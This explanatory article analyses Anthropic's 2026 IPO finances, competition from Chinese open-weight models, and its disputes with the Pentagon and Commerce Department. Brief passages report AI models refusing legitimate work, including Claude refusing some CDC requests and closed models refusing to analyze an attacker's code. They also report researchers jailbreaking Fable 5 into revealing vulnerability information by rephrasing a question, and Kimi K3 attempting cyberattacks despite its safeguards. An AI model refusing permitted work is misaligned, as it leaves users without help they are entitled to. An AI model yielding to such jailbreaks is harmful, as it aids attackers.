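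SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, rents capacity in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic. SpaceX's May prospectus described a contract at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic kept adding to the contract, and the total had reached $120.5 billion by October, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors put the monthly cost at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

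Anthropic could end its two SpaceX agreements before paying the full $120.5 billion. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can give 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, both agreements would be over by the end of May. The eight months from October to May would cost about $25 billion, a fifth of the total, even at the full rate.

SpaceX can end the arrangement just as easily, which could hurt Anthropic badly. SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the third quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic. The amount nearly equals Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing. Neither company has confirmed that the two figures cover the same computing, but if they do, about half of Anthropic's computing spending in the quarter went to a supplier that also sells competing AI models and could stop supplying it by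 the following summer.

The Broadcom leases are part of a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the machines inside. Anthropic secures the data center space early but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This is a sensible answer to the planning problem because the company will have a better forecast when it commits to chips. Forlini gives the rent as $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. At 9% interest, five equal yearly payments on that sum would total about $161 billion, so Forlini's figure and the $161.2 billion in the table probably cover the same leases.

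Broadcom lends Anthropic money for its computing rent through notes worth up to $42 billion, at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so every $10 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to $15.4 billion. Google may provide another $20 billion for infrastructure, and Amazon may provide $15 billion.

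Other lenders can finance the chips. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were offering to lenders. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay the lenders. Broadcom covers some of the loss if the chips are worth less than expected. The deal was reportedly meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, so investors who looked only at its borrowings would miss it.

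### From $518 billion to $895 billion

In its prospectus, Anthropic described investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). Documents give different figures for these investments, depending on what they count.

| Total | Reported | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 29 | Confidential draft prospectus | Computing over the next decade, most of it payable whether used or not |
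| $542 billion to $567 billion | October 26 | Public prospectus | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| up to $750 billion | October 26 | Public prospectus | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases and other deals |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | First amendment to the prospectus | All purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after September 30, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |

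The first figure comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Anthropic had not filed publicly then, so whoever reported the figure must have seen the confidential draft.

Only part of the $377 billion increase between the September and November totals came from commitments Anthropic took on in those five weeks. The Google commitment alone rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the prospectus and the amendment, and Anthropic began signing the Anthropic Direct leases around the end of September. But the November total also includes leases of up to 20 years, while the September total covered computing over a decade.

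About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, may never come due, because it depends on conditions that may not be met or on contracts that can be terminated. Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda, for example, includes a $34.9 billion commitment that ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including them would bring the total above $1 trillion.

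### Sound or reckless?

Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's level. The company acknowledged in its prospectus that it needed growth to generate the cash for these commitments: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

| Growth from October 2026 | Revenue over four quarters | Share needed for commitments |
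|---|---|---|
| The growth rate falls by two thirds every quarter, as it did in the third | $81.7 billion | 85% |
| Revenue rises by $5.4 billion every quarter | $122 billion | 57% |
| Revenue grows by 47% every quarter | $193.6 billion | 36% |

The first and last revenue figures come from Cape Fear Advisors. In the middle case, Anthropic would spend about the same share of its revenue on computing as it did in the third quarter, when it roughly broke even.

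Critics of the spending point out that little of this revenue is certain. By June, customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future sales, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes suppliers in the coming year. In May, RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) had similarly criticized the company for depending on an enormous buildout to turn a profit.

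A harder problem is that Anthropic could lose its sources of money all at once. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose that money just when sales disappoint. Lenders would worry at the same time, and some of Anthropic's smaller suppliers need loans to build what they have promised. Anthropic could try to rent out spare machines, but if demand for Claude fell, demand for AI in general would probably fall too, and nobody would pay much to rent them.

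The case that Anthropic could pay for its computing rests mostly on the cash it raised. On August 12, the same week as the first reports on the investor meetings, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the AI research organization Epoch AI, argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the buildout. This proved right over the following months. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its IPO in November and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). The total of $117.6 billion before fees was enough to pay the coming year's commitments without any revenue.

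The private sale looks circular because Google, Microsoft and Broadcom put in money that Anthropic will pay back to them for computing. But $26.0 billion is small compared with the computing contracts, and public investors bought most of the IPO at the same price. The suppliers' shares carry no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The IPO money and the $131 billion Anthropic already had add up to about $249 billion. If growth nearly stopped, as in the first row of the table, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. Costs other than computing, excluding the donation charges, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic would fall short by a roughly estimated $11 billion in the first year.

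After that, whether Anthropic could pay depends on when the remaining $826 billion comes due. If it pays evenly over ten years, it would fall short by about $22 billion a year, which it could cover from savings for the whole decade. If the payments all fall within five years, the shortfall would be about $104 billion a year, and the money would run out in early 2030. If Anthropic dropped all the conditional and terminable contracts, the money would last roughly a year and a half longer.

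## Competition from cheaper Chinese models

Anthropic owes its suppliers far more than its customers have promised to spend, so a general fall in AI prices would hurt it badly. Investors had a new reason to fear such a fall in August, because the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on July 16, less than four weeks before the Journal's story about the meetings. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a text ranking by the evaluation company Arena, and it cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

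### Models, prices and users

Two other Chinese developers had released strong models that spring and summer. DeepSeek launched V4 on April 24 (Hanks, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pricing & API Migration (2026)*). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on June 13 and published the weights three days later (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

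The table gives summer list prices per million tokens. The DeepSeek prices come from *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, by karozieminski (2026), who checked them on August 5. The GLM-5.2 prices come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and the K3 prices come from *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by Solvimon, which sells billing software. The Claude prices are calculated from the 40% discount and Solvimon's statement that Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, was 20% cheaper than Opus 5.

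| Model | Released in 2026 | Text it reads | Text it writes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 24 | $0.14 | $0.28 | Open, MIT license |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | $0.435 | $0.87 | Open, MIT license |
| GLM-5.2 | June 13 | $1.40 | $4.40 | Open, MIT license |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | $3 | $15 | Open, custom license |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | late May, late July | $5 | $25 | Closed |

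It is hard to tell how many Western companies used the Chinese models. Ramp's data showed that open-source and Chinese models were not driving businesses' spending, but Ramp tracks payments, and a company can use an open-weight model without paying its developer. For example, a company can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines or, as Dataconomy reports, use it through Cloudflare or more than 20 third-party coding tools. Some Western products also contain Chinese models. The Composer 2 model in Cursor, an American coding tool, was built on Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

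Chinese models also appealed to users for reasons besides price. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after US restrictions took Fable 5 off the market, and cited those restrictions as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to TNW's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Investigators of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 after closed American models refused to analyze the attacker's code.

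The only available market share figure is not very useful. *Anthropic struggling with Chinese competition, its own safety obsession*, an automatically updated web page, puts Claude's share at 29.1% in March 2025 and 13.3% a year later, but doesn't identify the market or the data. Anthropic's revenue grew many times over in that year. If the figure is real, it probably measures share of tokens, which can fall while revenue grows because input tokens cost about 36 times as much for Opus as for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

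The Chinese developers' own sales were far smaller than Anthropic's. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Anthropic took in that much about every 12 days in the second quarter of 2025. But a model can push Anthropic's prices down more than its developer's revenue suggests, because other companies can sell it too.

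### Why published weights push prices down

Only Anthropic and the cloud companies it works with can sell Claude, so Anthropic has a lot of control over the price. Once a developer publishes a model under the MIT license, any cloud company can download it and sell the same model. Customers have little reason to pay one host more than another, apart from speed and reliability, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the machines.

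DeepSeek V4 Flash is an example. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page lists the model at $0.09 and $0.18, about 36% below DeepSeek's own prices, and at roughly half of that for customers who can wait a day for their answers. (Doubleword offers immediate answers only in limited quantities.)

Hosts can charge so little partly because they don't have to train the model. Serving customers made up only about 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and a company hosting GLM-5.2 avoids the rest. Solvimon points out that an open model needs as much computing to run as a closed one of similar size, so open weights eliminate the developer's margin but not the cost of running the model. Anthropic uses that margin to fund its next model.

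Rolfes thought Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required a gross margin of 40% to 50% after all computing costs. Even a modest price cut could push the margin below that range. If prices fell by 14% and customers bought no more than before, the margin would drop from the 44% estimated for the second quarter to 35%. Rolfes' pessimistic scenario starts at a margin just below 35% and also assumes slower growth. It values Anthropic at $180 billion to $290 billion.

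Kimi K3 is a partial exception because, according to TechInformed, its license requires certain businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some protection from hosts that would undercut its prices.

### What the executives answered

No account includes Rao's answer to the questions about open models and margins. Executives did play down Chinese competition, in line with the public argument that most users want the best model. According to 凤凰网科技, that argument implied that Chinese systems were a fairly small threat, because they usually trail the best models by at least several months.

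### How many months behind?

The gap in months usually means how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI and CAISI both estimate it by combining many tests in a statistical model that accounts for each test's difficulty. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post written just after K3's release, applies Epoch's method to early results for K3, then repeats the estimate with an index by the company Artificial Analysis. The figure for DeepSeek comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

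| Chinese models | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The best at any time since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Digital Watch | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | about 6 (as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025) |
| Kimi K3, Epoch's index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The two results for K3 differ because the indexes weight skills differently. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 is good at programming. It did much worse in advanced mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability and considers Artificial Analysis' index a measure of everyday usefulness. Anthropic's investors have reason to take the shorter gap seriously, since programming is a large part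 of what Anthropic sells.

However, K3's scores probably overstate its ability. Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that they all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. He estimated the gap at six months, and at least four. Interconnects, another newsletter, estimated three to five months, down from a previous range of six to nine.

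Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Tests by the British and American governments are strong evidence that China has not caught up in at least one skill, cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20.

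The claim that Chinese models were months behind was correct in August. It is less clear that this lead was reassuring, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models released in the previous six months. If Chinese models are five or six months behind, a cheaper equivalent of a Claude model appears at about the time customers are leaving that model anyway. If the gap were two months, a large part of Anthropic's revenue might come from models with cheaper equivalents.

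The gap had not been shrinking steadily before K3. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 study.

### When the more expensive model pays

Suppose an agent working on a programming job reads 1 million tokens and writes 40,000. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real problems from public software projects, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and Opus 4.8 at 87.1%. Treating the rest as failures gives this comparison:

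| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reading | $1.40 | $5.00 |
| Price of writing | $0.18 | $1.00 |
| Price of one attempt | $1.58 | $6.00 |
| Chance of failure | 24.7% | 12.9% |
| Average total cost if a failure costs $10 | $4.05 | $7.29 |
| Average total cost if a failure costs $37.50 | $10.84 | $10.84 |
| Average total cost if a failure costs $100 | $26.28 | $18.90 |

Claude is the cheaper choice when a failure costs more than about $37.50, which covers less than 23 minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. Many bugs in business software take longer than that to find and fix, so it can make sense for a company to pay almost four times as much per attempt.

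This changes if the company has a cheap and reliable way to check results, such as an automatic test. It can then try GLM-5.2 first on every job and send only the failures to Claude. The average cost per job would be $3.06, about half the price of using Claude alone, and the company should solve at least as many problems. Anthropic would receive about $1.48 per job instead of $6. This seems a more realistic threat to its revenue than customers abandoning Claude completely.

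The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. According to Solvimon, recent Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than before. If Opus therefore uses 30% more tokens than assumed, an attempt costs $7.80 instead of $6, and the break-even point rises to about $53. K3 reasons at length on every request, which made comparable tasks 50% to 70% more expensive than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 despite similar prices per token. Using 60% more tokens would raise K3's cost for this job from $3.60 to $5.76 at list prices, close to Opus' original $6, although nobody seems to have compared K3 with Claude in this way.

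Miles Clements of Accel was talking about Fable 5 when he said that most people don't need the frontier, but the same reasoning applies to Chinese models. He is probably right about most people, and about work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice, such as sorting emails. But Anthropic earns most of its money from a small group of heavy users, many of them programmers, who have much better reasons to pay for fewer failures. The claim that most users want the most capable model is therefore harder to defend than the one Anthropic needs, which is that the users with the largest budgets want it.

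Rolfes also said those customers might stay because they have built Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software, and replacing it would be harder than just changing the model. Rolfes expected leads on benchmarks to fade faster than the difficulty of switching. But customers can reduce their use of Claude gradually while they try something else.

### Prices after August

Anthropic's pricing suggests it took cheaper competitors seriously. According to Solvimon, it canceled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5, a cheaper model than Opus, on August 10, the day the Journal's story came out. In September it introduced Opus 5.5 at a price 20% lower than Opus 5's.

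Solvimon links these moves to K3, but competition from OpenAI may have been at least as important. It could threaten Anthropic's margins even if Chinese models did not. OpenAI priced input for GPT-6 Sol 60% below GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price. As early as July, the analyst Max Weinbach told MarketWatch that K3 was overhyped and that OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper.

By late November, the gap between Chinese and American prices had narrowed. Moonshot's new flagship, K3.1 Pro, cost $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. DeepSeek had raised its prices, with V4 Pro's input price going from $0.435 in early August to $0.66 at quiet times and $1.32 at busy ones. V4 Pro was still far cheaper than any Claude model in Solvimon's comparison.

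### Did Chinese companies copy Claude?

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes much less computing than training from scratch. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this through millions of exchanges with Claude. If that is true, Anthropic's spending on each new Claude model also helps its cheaper rivals.

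The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, TNW reports. Fable 5 probably wasn't the main source, because it had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when K3 came out. Moonshot would have had much more time to copy older Claude models. Mowshowitz considers K3 "somewhat distilled", and scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of Chinese models' progress but cannot say how much.

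Critics answer that distillation is a normal part of AI development. They also consider Anthropic poorly placed to accuse others, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

### The July dispute over open models

After K3's release, US officials considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter in which they urged the government not to restrict open-weight models and defended distillation as "a widely used technique". Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not.

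Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, whether or not American businesses used its models. His second was that someone would use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help with that either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

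Instead, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The post rejected the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years.

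Many in the industry thought Anthropic was protecting its business. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stop until it had crippled open source. Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark said open weights competed with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, had already argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American AI companies would hardly lobby against open models unless they saw them as serious competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but agreed that restrictions could favor large AI companies.

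TNW accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June, the company had objected to the restrictions on Fable 5 because other models offered the same capability, which is close to the letter's argument against restricting open models. The article concedes that the cases differ, because Anthropic wanted to sell access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw, while nobody can withdraw published weights.

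The critics are right that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese rivals, and Anthropic already tests its own models. But a ban would have helped Anthropic's business more directly, as Amodei acknowledged in his post, and he had described the same dangers six months earlier, before K3. Government tests of K3 also support the case for mandatory testing, since UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

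Whether the proposals would work matters more to shareholders than Amodei's motives. According to TNW (2026), Amodei admitted that distillation is difficult to stop because Anthropic often can't identify the accounts responsible until they have copied a great deal. According to the post, distillation could bring Chinese models "within a few months of the US frontier". Amodei presented this in Washington as a danger that required government action, but executives treated competition from the same models as a minor problem in the investor meetings.

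### What the prospectus says

Anthropic expressed more concern about this competition in its October prospectus. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had tried to copy and distill its models and might continue. Such copying could make Claude less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper products, including ones that reproduce its abilities without its safety controls. Anthropic also warned that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell AI faster.

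The prospectus makes Anthropic's lead look harder to keep than the company's answers in August did. However, companies have good legal reasons to list as many risk factors as they can, and listing a risk doesn't show how likely it is. Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

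## The disputes with the Trump administration

The US government could cut off many of Anthropic's customers in a day, while Chinese developers could win them over only gradually. By August 2026, the government had tried twice. In late February, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Investors wanted to know how further government action would affect growth, according to the Journal, but no account of the meetings includes an answer.

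### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

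In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not reliable enough for a task where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not have protected Americans much.

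At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it, and Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

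Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so a literal reading would have cut Anthropic off from its main cloud suppliers. The formal notice that arrived on March 4 was much narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems.

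### Why the Pentagon objected

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He wrote that Anthropic had increased the risk by insisting on limits beyond those in the law, by demanding an "approval role" in operations and by becoming hostile in the press. Michael later explained that the approval role came from Anthropic's offer to waive a limit in some cases, which would have required the Pentagon to call the company in real time to ask.

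The government also pointed to two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

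A commander who relies on Claude has good reason to worry about refusals, and the first incident shows that they can happen unintentionally. But the Pentagon could have solved this by buying a different model, as Lin pointed out in March, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon's behavior is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

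### What Rao told the court

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. Krishna Rao, who would lead the investor meetings five months later, submitted a declaration on the financial damage. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of the declaration.

Rao's estimates depended on how customers interpreted the government's actions. If customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon, Anthropic stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue. Defense contractors and similar customers might cut their spending on Claude by 50% to 100% if they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. Allowing for how likely each customer was to take this broader view, Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" across the company.

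The Pentagon agreement itself hardly mattered financially, since it was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's run rate in July. The danger was that the dispute would drive away other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its non-defense work for the Food and Drug Administration. A major investor told Rao that the Pentagon had been asking the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

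Rao also warned that losses of customers and investors could reinforce each other. Investors avoid companies that are losing customers, and customers avoid suppliers that struggle to raise money. Anthropic needed outside capital to train its next models, so if investors stayed away long enough, it could end up with worse models and even fewer customers.

The harm Rao warned of in March did not occur, and Anthropic's sales and funding both kept growing that spring. This was partly because on March 26 Judge Lin suspended the designation before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, pending a full ruling. Rao also had reason to stress the danger in March, when Anthropic was asking for emergency help, and to play it down in August. But investors at the August meetings could read the declaration, so contradicting it would have been risky for Rao.

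In the second lawsuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic's later revenue suggests they were right that the financial harm would be contained, at least with the California injunction in place.

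### The June export order

On June 12, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who work at Anthropic, from using the two models. Officials cited jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans. It had little choice, since it presumably could not check the citizenship of every person who used Claude through a business customer.

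The legal theory seems to have come from the rules on "deemed exports". US export controls cover software and technical data as well as goods, and they have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* describes the June order as extending these rules to a new area. A basis in these rules would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

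Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly triggered the dispute. According to media reports summarized by Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the crackdown, according to the headline of The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

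Amazon was more plausibly acting on its researchers' alarm at the test results than trying to hurt a rival. It had a lot to lose from a shutdown, both as an investor in Anthropic and as a supplier of its computing, and some reports said it informed Anthropic first. Some analysts suspected a competitive motive because Amazon also sells competing models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases".

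Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would reveal the same information without a jailbreak. Many security executives agreed that the ability was normal in any model that writes secure code. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organized an open letter against the order, and DW counted more than 170 signatures. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who signed the letter, argued that the usual response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. He also complained about the secrecy: "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this."

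The absence of legislation or hearings before the June order worried investors as much as the order itself. Investors can follow a bill through Congress or comment on a proposed regulation, and a company has time to prepare for either. In Oninvest's *The Anthropic case*, Mikael Gorsky, an AI researcher at the Holon Institute of Technology, argued that the order was not a regulatory risk in the usual sense because it came from an executive decision without those steps.

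Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, 19 days after the order.

### What a shutdown could cost

The June order probably cost Anthropic little in immediate sales. Fable 5 later accounted for about 11% of spending by Ramp's customers. If that share held for all customers, the model would bring in roughly $600 million a month at July's run rate, or $380 million in 19 days. The loss was probably smaller, because customers could switch to an older Claude model. Anthropic had also planned to include the new models in paid subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra for them. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that AI companies typically subsidize their most powerful models at first, and that the government had in effect shortened this expensive period.

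A broader order covering all the recent models, which together bring in more than 80% of revenue, would be much worse. Anthropic could lose up to $4.3 billion of the $5.4 billion a month it was taking in by July. It would still owe its suppliers for much of its computing, which cost $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic had enough cash to survive this for a long time, but few investors would then value it at nearly $1 trillion.

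Even a small chance of such an order therefore matters more than the June losses. A 1% chance of losing half of a $965 billion valuation is an expected loss of about $4.8 billion, more than ten times the estimated lost sales of Fable 5.

Foreign customers may also leave before anything else happens. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The United Kingdom asked for an exemption and the US government refused. This damage is harder to measure because it is mostly contracts that Anthropic never signs, and it may continue long after the models return. It also affects OpenAI and Google, whose foreign customers depend on the same government.

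### Would it happen again?

Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, thought in June that the dispute would pass without deterring investors. He told DW that the market expected the government to lift the restrictions soon. As evidence, he cited Kalshi, a prediction market where traders put the chance of Anthropic announcing an IPO before November 1 at 85%, little changed from before the order.

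Linthicum also expected a truce within 48 hours, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". He thought the government would inevitably take an interest in any company that spent huge sums building something powerful enough to scare people. He warned that the order could make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model, and said Anthropic hurt itself most by fighting the government.

Ritter was right about the offering. The restrictions on Fable 5 ended within three weeks, and Anthropic filed publicly on October 26. But Kalshi's odds were about whether the IPO would happen, and investors could still buy in at a lower price. Both parts of Linthicum's schedule were wrong. The truce took much longer than two days, and in late October Anthropic was still describing new export controls as a possibility. His broader point holds up better, because settling one dispute did not prevent the next. The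 June order came from a different department than the February one and had a different justification.

### Relations at the time of the meetings

When the Journal's story appeared on the evening of August 10, the worst of the export dispute was over, but both Pentagon lawsuits were undecided. Lin had heard final arguments in California on July 30, and Parloff (2026) live-blogged the hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin already seemed skeptical of the government's case, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In Washington, the two sides had finished their written arguments on August 3.

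The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in the spring that its ban on Anthropic stood despite Lin's injunction. In June, the department announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Hegseth also celebrated the export order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out.

Other parts of the government were friendlier. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials held talks that Anthropic described as productive about Mythos, its model that finds security holes. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. In July, the White House sided with Anthropic in accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Fable. Investors therefore had to assess a government that was fighting Anthropic in court while working with it on cybersecurity.

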